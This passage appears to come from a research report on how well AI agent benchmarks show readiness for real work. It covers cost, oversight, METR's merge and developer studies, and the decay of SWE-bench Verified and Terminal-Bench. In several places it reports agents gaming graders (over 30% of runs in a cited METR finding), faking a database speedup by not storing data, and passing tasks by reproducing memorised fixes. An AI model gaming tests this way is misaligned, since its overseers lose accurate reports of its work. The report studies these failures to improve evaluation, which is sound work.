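No benchmark met all the criteria. Cost figures appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness measures in 1.9%, and only one paper included both. Just eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration and logistics.

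The model's labels are more reliable for some criteria than for others. Its agreement with the researchers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 1 for cost but only 0.29 for whether a benchmark tested a whole process. The model labelled more benchmarks as meeting that criterion than the researchers did, so it is less likely to have missed a qualifying one. It labelled fewer as relevant to the public sector, so it may have missed some there. The main finding is still fairly safe, because a benchmark could meet every criterion only if its paper reported both cost and fairness, and almost none did.

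The finding is less damning than it sounds. An official could get cost data from one benchmark and fairness data from another, as long as both tested the same agent on similar work. And even a benchmark that met every criterion wouldn't show that an agent was ready for a particular office. Rystrøm and colleagues describe their criteria as a minimum for an informative benchmark.

### What a readiness case would contain

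A readiness case is the collected evidence that an agent is fit for one particular use. For the office manager, it might contain the following.

| Evidence | What the manager would learn |
|---|---|
| Local tasks | Whether the agent can handle this office's calendars, rules and unclear requests |
| Repeated runs | Which tasks it completes every time, however staff word them |
| Cost | The price of each completed task, including failed runs and staff time |
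| Error severity | How much harm the mistakes do and whether staff can undo them |
| Oversight | Which results a person must check and how many mistakes that person catches |
| Monitored trial | What happens with real meetings, and when to stop |

The manager should decide what results would be good enough before seeing any. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the runs and keeping the measures separate. In a single combined score, a low price could offset harmful errors.

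*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a failed run can cost as much as a successful one, which makes costs easy to underestimate. If each run costs $1 and 60% succeed, a completed task costs $1.67 on average, not including the cost of checking it.

The severity of failures needs its own entry because a pass-or-fail grader scores them all the same. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating how mature an agent is, gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to cancel their last order, and the agent cancels every order on the account. Most benchmarks would score this the same as cancelling nothing. The scheme holds back the rating of any agent that lacks controls on actions with serious consequences, limits on how long it can run, or a way to make failures visible.

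The value of oversight depends on whether the agent's confidence helps staff find its mistakes. In the simplest arrangement, the office accepts a result when the agent is confident and sends the rest to a person. Chatrath and colleagues give the reliability of the whole arrangement as:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of results the office accepts unchecked, a is the share of those that are right, and h is how often the person gets the other cases right. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of tasks and h is 95%. The first agent is right on 90% of the half it is most confident about. If the office accepts that half and a person checks the rest, the share of final results that are right is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 92.5%. The second agent's confidence doesn't predict which of its results are right, so the accepted results are right only 60% of the time, and people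 would have to check about 93% of its work to reach the same accuracy.

Chatrath and colleagues found a milder version of this when they tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital patients' records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability would require people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The team chose each agent's review rule on some cases and tested it on others. However, they assumed a success rate for the human reviewers instead of measuring one, and few hospitals would accept 76% reliability. The study shows how to compare the agents' need for supervision, but it doesn't show that either is ready to be deployed.

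Supervision can also make an agent more useful than its score suggests. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Most agent benchmarks test agents working alone, so they don't measure these gains.

A monitored trial comes last because it exposes real people to the agent's mistakes. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a web page that accompanies the reliability study, recommends that organisations set thresholds before deploying an agent and report incidents afterwards. Rehearsals can't replace the trial, since real staff and customers behave in ways that test designers don't foresee.

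### Slow, private and hard to compare

The main weakness of this view is practical, because good evidence about readiness takes time to gather and models change quickly. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, describes tests in which the company Kamiwaza AI ran most models eight times on 570 office-style items. The company left out some well-known models because they were too slow, and a new version of another model came out as testing was ending. Even with eight runs, the estimate of how much a model's score varies between runs was uncertain by about 27%.

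Repeated runs are also expensive. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that running a coding agent once on all of SWE-bench could cost over $8,000 at the spending limit the agent's developers had set. Eight runs could cost over $64,000, more than most small offices and many university teams can afford.

The most relevant evidence is often private too. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of three products from the Chinese company Tencent, including its meeting software. It reports average success, success on all three attempts, and cost per task, which is much of what a buyer would want to know. But the tasks and environments are private so that developers can't train on them, which means outsiders can't check the grader or see whether the tasks resemble their own work. A bank or a benefits office would have even stronger reasons for secrecy,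 because its realistic tasks contain people's personal details.

Private tests are also hard to compare. If one supplier reports 95% reliability on its customers' easiest requests and another reports 85% on a mix of easy and hard ones, an official can't tell which agent is better. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could tune their agents to reliability measures without fixing the underlying faults, or use good results to justify deploying too early.

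Buyers and officials will therefore go on using public scores, and the scores are useful to them because capability is related to readiness, though distinct from it. An agent that fails most simulated rescheduling tasks is very unlikely to be ready for a real calendar, so a public score can help a buyer decide which agents to test, but it can't justify skipping the test.

Benchmark authors can reduce the work that test requires. If they publish the result of every run instead of only the average, a buyer can calculate pass^k and see which kinds of task an agent fails. If they report the number of tokens as well as the price, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change. They can also record which failures altered something they shouldn't have, such as another person's appointment. The office manager would still have to find out how well the agent works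 in an office that keeps half its appointments on paper.

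## Whether benchmark scores predict performance at work

Buyers who can't afford to test an agent themselves have to assume that its benchmark score is some guide to how it will do at work. Most of the evidence on this comes from software, where researchers can have the same agent-written code graded automatically and reviewed by people who know what the project needs.

### Passing tests and passing review

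In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR first spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, mainly on how to test and submit its work. The agent passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then picked one attempt per task at random and judged that none produced code the project could accept without substantial extra work. The code often did what the task asked, but had too few tests, broke formatting rules or was hard to maintain.

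This was a small study of one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. The tasks were large, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines. METR (2026) followed it with a bigger study of SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are much smaller (about 17 changed lines in the sample). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to find out how often the tests reject good work. The tests had rejected good work on one of 27 tasks.

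Maintainers don't always agree about which patches are good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%.

The agents passed the tests on about 56% of tasks. After the adjustment, maintainers would have merged their patches on about 32%, a gap of 24 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR's standard error for the adjusted gap is 2.7 points, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 human patches, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points.

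Maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style, and others because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else. The mix of reasons differed between models with almost the same score. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, close to Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but its code quality was substantially worse.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. But METR also asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study is from September 2025, so authors shouldn't apply the 24-point gap to current agents.

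It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Scores rose 9.6 points a year faster under the automatic tests than under review, but when METR counted only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

### Developers with and without AI

A patch that passes review may still save no time if writing the instructions and checking the result takes longer than doing the work. METR tested for this in a 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

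METR later noted that the result surprised experts partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. But SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix a problem alone, while the trial tested whether AI helps someone who already knows the project.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks.

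The slowdown is therefore not a sound basis for claims about current agents. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence that agents are useful at work comes from asking their users.

### Delegated work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how often agents succeed at the tasks their own staff give them. OpenAI released two posts on this in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November.

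In the September analysis, an AI agent read records of researchers' sessions, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably tilts the results towards work that is easy to check, a bias that benchmarks also have. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

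The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the November post's figures for how often agents finished tasks without help. The first two rows below show those rates. The other two rows come from fitting METR's time-horizon curve to those rates, treating every task in each range as if it took the range's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
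|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons are rough estimates, especially at 80%, where the curve extends far below the shortest tasks in the data. But the trend depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Someone could use the same data to argue either that agents are improving rapidly at real work or that they are barely becoming more dependable.

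Part of the improvement may also come from the researchers. The mix of tasks changed during the year, and people may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

An average across all tasks also hides large differences between kinds of work. A single benchmark score couldn't have predicted both of the results that Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*: OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

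Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even though agents have taken over some parts of the work.

### How Naam's ratios work

Naam compares these internal results with what benchmarks would lead people to expect. At 80% success, the expected horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam takes the Google figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

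METR estimates a model's expected horizon indirectly, by converting the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into an equivalent METR time horizon. Dividing this expected horizon by the horizon inside the company gives the ratio.

The ratios of 33 and 41 use estimates for the same models that the companies' staff were using. Naam also compares the internal horizons with the estimated 80% horizon of the best models available on 1 September 2026, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The choice of models therefore changes the ratio about fourfold. METR has also called its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the 26.7-hour estimate is well beyond that.

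A bigger problem is that the two horizons may measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to a project, who in its own comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as engineers familiar with the code. In its September post, OpenAI says only that its figures estimate how long "a human" would take. If that human is an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, a task that METR would count as five hours might count as one hour or less at OpenAI. Correcting for that difference would reduce the ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. If that human is a newcomer, no correction is needed.

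Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, for example because the data doesn't exist or the idea doesn't work. Naam lists this among critics' objections. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but employers can't. If 20% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's two ranges were impossible, October's success rates on the possible ones would be 57.5% and 43.8%. The implied 80% horizon would then rise from 16 minutes to 44, a large increase but far too small to explain a factor of 33 by itself.

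OpenAI's unaided success rates also don't count a task as a success if a researcher stepped in, even if the researcher only answered one short question and then got a finished experiment. That researcher would probably be happy with the agent. Benchmark instructions usually contain everything the agent needs, so the question wouldn't have come up on a benchmark.

The ratio also depends on the success rate chosen. At 50%, October's figures imply a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. After METR's November update, reporters put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at a working week, which is about 18 times as long. Naam's ratio for the best models at 80% is 133.

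Naam is right that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of task they can hand over at work. The internal data is direct evidence against that reading, and only a combination of the objections could explain the whole gap. But the ratios of 33 and 41 are not correction factors. Dividing a benchmark horizon by 33 to estimate real-world performance would mean relying on one company's tasks and an unknown definition of human time.

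### Evidence that agents do substantial work

Agents have also completed projects far larger than anything in METR's suite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and Claude did the work in 11 days with one engineer supervising. A forecast based on a 12-minute horizon would not have predicted this.

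One successful project isn't enough to estimate a success rate, since people are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned. Claude also had a supervisor, so the project is weak evidence of how well it works unaided. But most employers would buy supervised work, which most benchmarks don't test.

The way OpenAI's researchers use agents also suggests they find them valuable. In mid-August, according to OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. By October, The Rundown AI reports, the figure was $2,400. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically trade 40% of their team's staff for three months' access to frontier agents. But in interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

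Researchers at an AI company have reasons to be enthusiastic about AI and don't pay for their own use of it. METR's trial also showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI saves them time. OpenAI has some evidence that doesn't depend on its researchers' opinions. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. OpenAI found no sign that the requests had moved to another channel staffed by people.

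Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates, because an agent could lead a quarter of the work and still fail many of the tasks people give it.

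### Why scores and work come apart

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes an agent that the computer scientist Ion Stoica presented at a conference. The agent was asked to speed up a simple database, and it made the database about six times faster by no longer storing any data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's program calculated each value on request.

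Stoica and colleagues use two terms for what went wrong. The requirement gap is everything people want from the software but leave out of the written instructions. Nobody had written that the database must store whatever users put in it, because that seemed obvious. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real ones ("model" here means the assumed operating environment, not an AI model). Real users store values that no program could work out from a pattern. Closing one gap wouldn't necessarily have closed the other. A written rule about storage doesn't help if the test can't detect a violation, and other requirements could still be missing from the instructions even if the test data were more realistic.

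The maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches because of a requirement gap. The tests covered what the code should do but not the project's coding conventions. In the office benchmark, an unstated requirement might be that nobody books meetings with the director on a Friday afternoon. There is a model gap for the office that keeps half its appointments on paper, because the simulated calendar contains every appointment, while the office's real calendar is missing the ones on paper.

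Experienced staff fill many of these gaps from memory. They know which client is difficult and why the last attempt failed. An agent lacks that context unless someone writes it down. Lorica points out that a second agent to review the work may not help, because it reads the same incomplete instructions and can make the same mistake.

Training probably widens the difference between benchmark scores and performance at work. The tasks that suit trial-and-error training are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so agents get the most practice on work that resembles the test. This can't be the whole explanation, since programs can grade a lot of coding and OpenAI's agents still failed most of the complex inference tasks.

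The same mechanisms help explain why the Bun rewrite went well. The old program showed what the new one had to do, so people had to explain very little, and the old program's tests could check much of the result under realistic conditions. An author could reasonably expect benchmark results to carry over better to work like this than to a job where the goal is vague and only an experienced person can tell whether the result is good.

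### What authors can say about transfer

A paper that releases a coding benchmark scored by automatic tests can say that a passing patch is often not ready to use, and cite METR's merge study as evidence. It can't say how much its own scores overstate usable work, because METR studied one benchmark, one scaffold and models that are now more than a year old. Papers that release benchmarks for office work have even less evidence to cite and should say that how well their scores predict performance at work is unknown.

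Papers can be more definite about how their tests differ from a job. If agents get one attempt with no feedback, supervised agents may do better than the score suggests. If the instructions contain everything the agent needs, agents at work will often do worse. Both facts help readers even if nobody has measured the size of either effect. METR stresses that its results don't make benchmarks useless for comparing models, so authors needn't withdraw a ranking even if the absolute scores are too high.

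Authors who want to make a stronger claim can repeat METR's design on a small scale. They could mix 50 passing runs with some work by people and ask staff who do the job whether they would accept each result, without telling them who produced it. If staff accepted half of the agents' work, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. That margin is too wide to separate two similar agents, but an office manager could still use the result to judge whether a pass usually means finished work.

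## Whether the limitations stated at release stay accurate

When authors ask staff to judge an agent's passing work, the findings apply only to the agents and tasks at that time. Companies may quote the benchmark for years, while newer agents attempt the tasks and the software behind the tasks changes. But the limitations statement usually isn't updated after release. Almost none of the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues scored had a plan to update the tasks.

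SWE-bench Verified is a good case for checking whether stated limitations stay accurate, because OpenAI described the benchmark's limitations in 2024 and audited it again less than two years later.

### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

Each task in the original SWE-bench comes from a reported problem that one of 12 open-source Python projects later fixed. The agent gets the report and the code, and the grader runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well.

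OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task that required the agent to produce a warning in the exact words developers had agreed on in a discussion it couldn't see. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to monitor how autonomous its models were becoming, and impossible tasks like this made the models look less capable than they were. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three people judging each one, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but success also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

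In a short limitations statement in the announcement, OpenAI wrote that models had probably seen some tasks in training, because the projects are public, and that the tasks covered only a narrow part of what an autonomous agent might do. OpenAI also published the developers' labels for every task they had screened, but did not estimate how many faulty tasks remained among the 500.

The developers had mainly looked for tests that reject good fixes, whereas Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for tests that accept bad ones. They had a language model write extra tests, then ran them on the original human fixes and on agents' patches that had already passed. Two of the researchers examined each case where the results differed. They found that 26 of the 500 tasks had inadequate tests, and that 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong. The program that reads the test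 results also had faults, and correcting them exposed 79 wrong patches. After all the corrections, 11 leaderboard entries (24.4%) changed rank, and the agents in first and second place tied. These faults had been in the benchmark from the start, but OpenAI couldn't have described them in 2024 because nobody had found them.

By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

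- 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are most likely. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those were the only faulty tasks and no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best agent had already scored 80.9%.

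GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning named the software release that had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or specific details of the task word for word.

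OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Its 2024 warning about contamination was correct, but readers could not tell from it when contamination had become large enough to affect comparisons between leading models. Other limitations became clear only after release. For example, METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

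### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI had built it from longer and more realistic tasks. Scale Labs reported that the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 23% on it, while most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's contamination tests found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI still warned that the benchmark was "not perfect".

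Five months after the recommendation, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted it and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set), and a panel of five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI did not review the other 445 tasks this way, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

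The top score on the public tasks had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 482 to 531 of the tasks were sound, depending on which review is right. The best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Some of these had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have happened to meet an unstated requirement or been trained on the original fix. Readers can't correct such a score by adding or subtracting the number of broken tasks.

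OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which coding benchmarks people trust, but some of its findings have independent support. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that, without access to OpenAI's post, flagged both tasks OpenAI had used as examples of unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Earlier signs of trouble with SWE-Bench Pro had also appeared, but they were scattered, and a buyer who had read only OpenAI's February recommendation would have missed them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis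 had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### What changes after release

Some limitations stay accurate after release. SWE-bench Verified, for example, will always cover 12 Python projects. But statements about contamination, difficulty, the environment and the grader's accuracy go out of date, often at different speeds.

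Contamination tends to get worse once the tasks are public, because every new model may have trained on them or on discussions of them. An author can accurately write at release that no existing model has seen the tasks, but this may not be true of the next model.

A benchmark can saturate within months, as the rise in scores on SWE-Bench Pro shows. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found that a benchmark's age and scale strongly predicted saturation and that keeping the test set private made little difference. The second finding is plausible because a private test set can keep answers out of training data but can't stop models from getting better at the tasks.

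Environments also decay, and live websites are not the only cause. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Its makers were unusually careful before release. People and language models reviewed the tasks, and testers looked for ways to cheat. Users still filed more than 50 reports of faults within months.

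Buchanan and colleagues found 28 tasks that needed repair, some for more than one reason. In 12 of them, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package. In 16, the grader's requirements didn't match the instructions. For example, one grader failed any agent that altered a database file, although the instructions didn't forbid it. In eight, the agent or the grader had too little time, memory or disk space.

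When 19 agents were run on the original and repaired versions of the benchmark, individual scores moved by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to above 50%, mostly because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. The overall order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Readers of the old results could therefore still trust large differences between agents, but not small differences or the scores themselves.

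The study also found that the time limit affected scores. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's scaffold than with Terminal-Bench's. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as much time, so the model scored lower with Terminal-Bench's scaffold mainly because that scaffold was slower.

A harmless weakness in a grader can also become serious as agents improve. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, OSWorld and WebArena, and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without completing a single task. This doesn't mean that the agents on those leaderboards cheated, but the researchers cite a METR finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the grader in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Benchmark authors therefore can't assume that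 agents won't exploit such weaknesses.

The Berkeley researchers also tried to repair the benchmarks. Their first patches stopped almost all of the original attacks, but a new search found others. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The remaining benchmarks had weaknesses in their basic design that patches couldn't remove.

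These repairs were experiments, not official releases. Maintainers have also made repairs, though mostly for other reasons. The repairs to Terminal-Bench, one of the ten, mainly dealt with unclear instructions, changes outside the benchmark and tight resource limits. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, however, announced a repaired version of CVE-Bench that closed shortcuts agents could use.

### Version numbers, error logs and re-scored results

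*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that a benchmark needs more than one review over its lifetime. But if maintainers repair a benchmark without changing its name, two scores that look comparable may come from different tests. Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers, such as 4.0.0, so that evaluators know what to do with existing results.

| Part that increases | Typical change | Existing results |
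|---|---|---|
| First | New tasks, reworded instructions, more time or memory | Run the agents again |
| Second | A corrected grader | Grade the saved runs again |
| Third | Corrected documentation | Keep the results |

Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents eight hours for each task. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated graders, so evaluators who had saved their runs could regrade them without paying for new runs.

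Readers also need to know how a new version affects scores. Two of the eight tasks that Terminal-Bench removed were saturated, meaning that all of the latest models had passed them in all five attempts. Suppose the makers of the office benchmark removed 15 saturated tasks from their 150. The agent that had passed 90 tasks would now pass 75 of 135, and its score would drop from 60% to 55.6% although the agent hadn't changed. If the makers publish old and new scores for the same agents, a journalist is less likely to report that the agent got worse.

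A public error log records which faults were found and fixed between versions. Terminal-Bench's maintainers show which reported faults they confirmed and how they fixed them, and they keep a record of changes for each task. Someone with an old score can look up the faults that affected it, which a rewritten limitations section alone would not allow. METR's dated correction to its time-horizon chart likewise let readers who had quoted the earlier figures see what was wrong with them.

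Re-scoring is possible only if somebody kept what the agents produced. Yu and colleagues could correct the SWE-bench leaderboards because most entrants had published their patches. Benchmark authors can make re-scoring easier by asking entrants for complete runs when they accept a score.

Organisations that run other people's benchmarks can also tell readers about the limitations. On its results page for *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI puts the label "Flawed" next to the benchmark's name and explains that it uses only 484 of the 500 tasks. Readers see this warning with the scores, even if they never open the original announcement.

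### Retirement and the audit trail

Repairing a benchmark can't remove its tasks from a model's training data, so some benchmarks have to be retired. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that authors plan for retirement when they create a benchmark. It also proposes public lists of retired benchmarks, with reasons for each retirement and a way for the developers to appeal.

Saturation could be one criterion for retiring the office benchmark. If two agents both score around 95% on 150 tasks and their results are independent, their scores have to differ by about five points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Since 100% is only five points away, the benchmark can no longer rank agents at that level. It could still show whether a much cheaper agent can do the same tasks, so the authors should state which use they are ending.

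Ganhotra proposes a broader rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also report how the benchmark was reviewed, what was removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the authors did to limit leaks into training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would also report a separate score for that part. The rule would also cover companies' private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but did not explain what was in it or how it was checked.

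SWE-bench Verified shows why the record of a benchmark's flaws should cover individual tasks. OpenAI published the labels its developers gave each task in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it released no such labels from its 2026 audits. Outsiders know roughly how many tasks OpenAI considers broken but not which ones, so they can't recalculate a score without them.

A second score could also mislead people. If an agent passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 20 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, removing those 82 raises its score from 80% to 90.9%. But OpenAI had audited only tasks that a model often failed, so the remaining 418 could still include many whose tests accept wrong patches. The higher score would correct for unfair failures but still count any undeserved passes. An audit trail therefore has to record how the auditors chose which tasks to check.

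### Who pays for upkeep

Academic authors can reasonably object that they have no money for this work. A grant may pay for building a benchmark but not for years of repairs, and the students who wrote the code leave. The reviews at OpenAI were far beyond most university budgets. They included three judgements on each of 1,699 tasks, or about 5,100 in total, and at least 2,250 more in the two audits in 2026.

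Finding faults has become much cheaper. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per task on generating tests, which would come to $800 for all of SWE-bench Verified. They also needed 300 hours of server time and had to review the results themselves. Maintainers can find tasks that have stopped working by regularly running the known correct solutions. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, every fault caused by an outside change broke the task's correct solution.

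AI auditors can narrow the search for other faults, but people still have to check their findings. The precision and recall that Buchanan and colleagues report imply that their tool flagged 35 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that maintainers repaired. If the maintainers had read only those 35, they would have skipped more than half the tasks but missed eight faulty ones. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues applied their tool to 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, only 58% of the tool's findings closely matched a fault that the maintainers had repaired. Some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed, but the 25.7% is still a rough estimate.

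Repairing tasks and rerunning agents remain expensive, and a popular benchmark is more likely to find sponsors. Terminal-Bench pays for its leaderboard runs with grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute. It is fair for AI companies to contribute, since they use benchmark scores to promote their models. But companies on the leaderboard are then funding the people who decide which tasks to change, so a public record of those decisions is especially important.

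A small university team with no sponsor can't be expected to repair its benchmark indefinitely, but it can put a date and version number on its limitations statement, provide a public place to report errors, and say until when it will respond to them. After that date, it can mark the benchmark as unmaintained, which takes a few minutes and warns later users that nobody has checked the tasks since.

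## Whether stated limitations reach journalists, buyers and policymakers

A notice that a benchmark is unmaintained helps only the people who see it. News stories drop most caveats but keep some, and authors have some influence over which. Authors therefore have a reason to write caveats, despite the common complaint that they always disappear before they reach journalists, buyers and officials.

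There seems to be no published experiment in which people see an AI benchmark result with and without its limitations. The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who use benchmarks and from experiments on health news.

### What experienced readers already know

Hardy and colleagues interviewed eight researchers, eight people who worked on products and three people in policy. The people in products and policy wanted more than a comparison between models. One policy researcher said that deciding how society should respond to AI requires knowing models' absolute capabilities, which benchmarks rarely show. A scientist who built safety tests for a company's products felt "very nervous" when colleagues called a model ready to launch because of a benchmark.

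Another interviewee compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. An engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. Those scores might be too low to rely on, or very good if people score 60%. Interviewees often asked for a human baseline for this reason.

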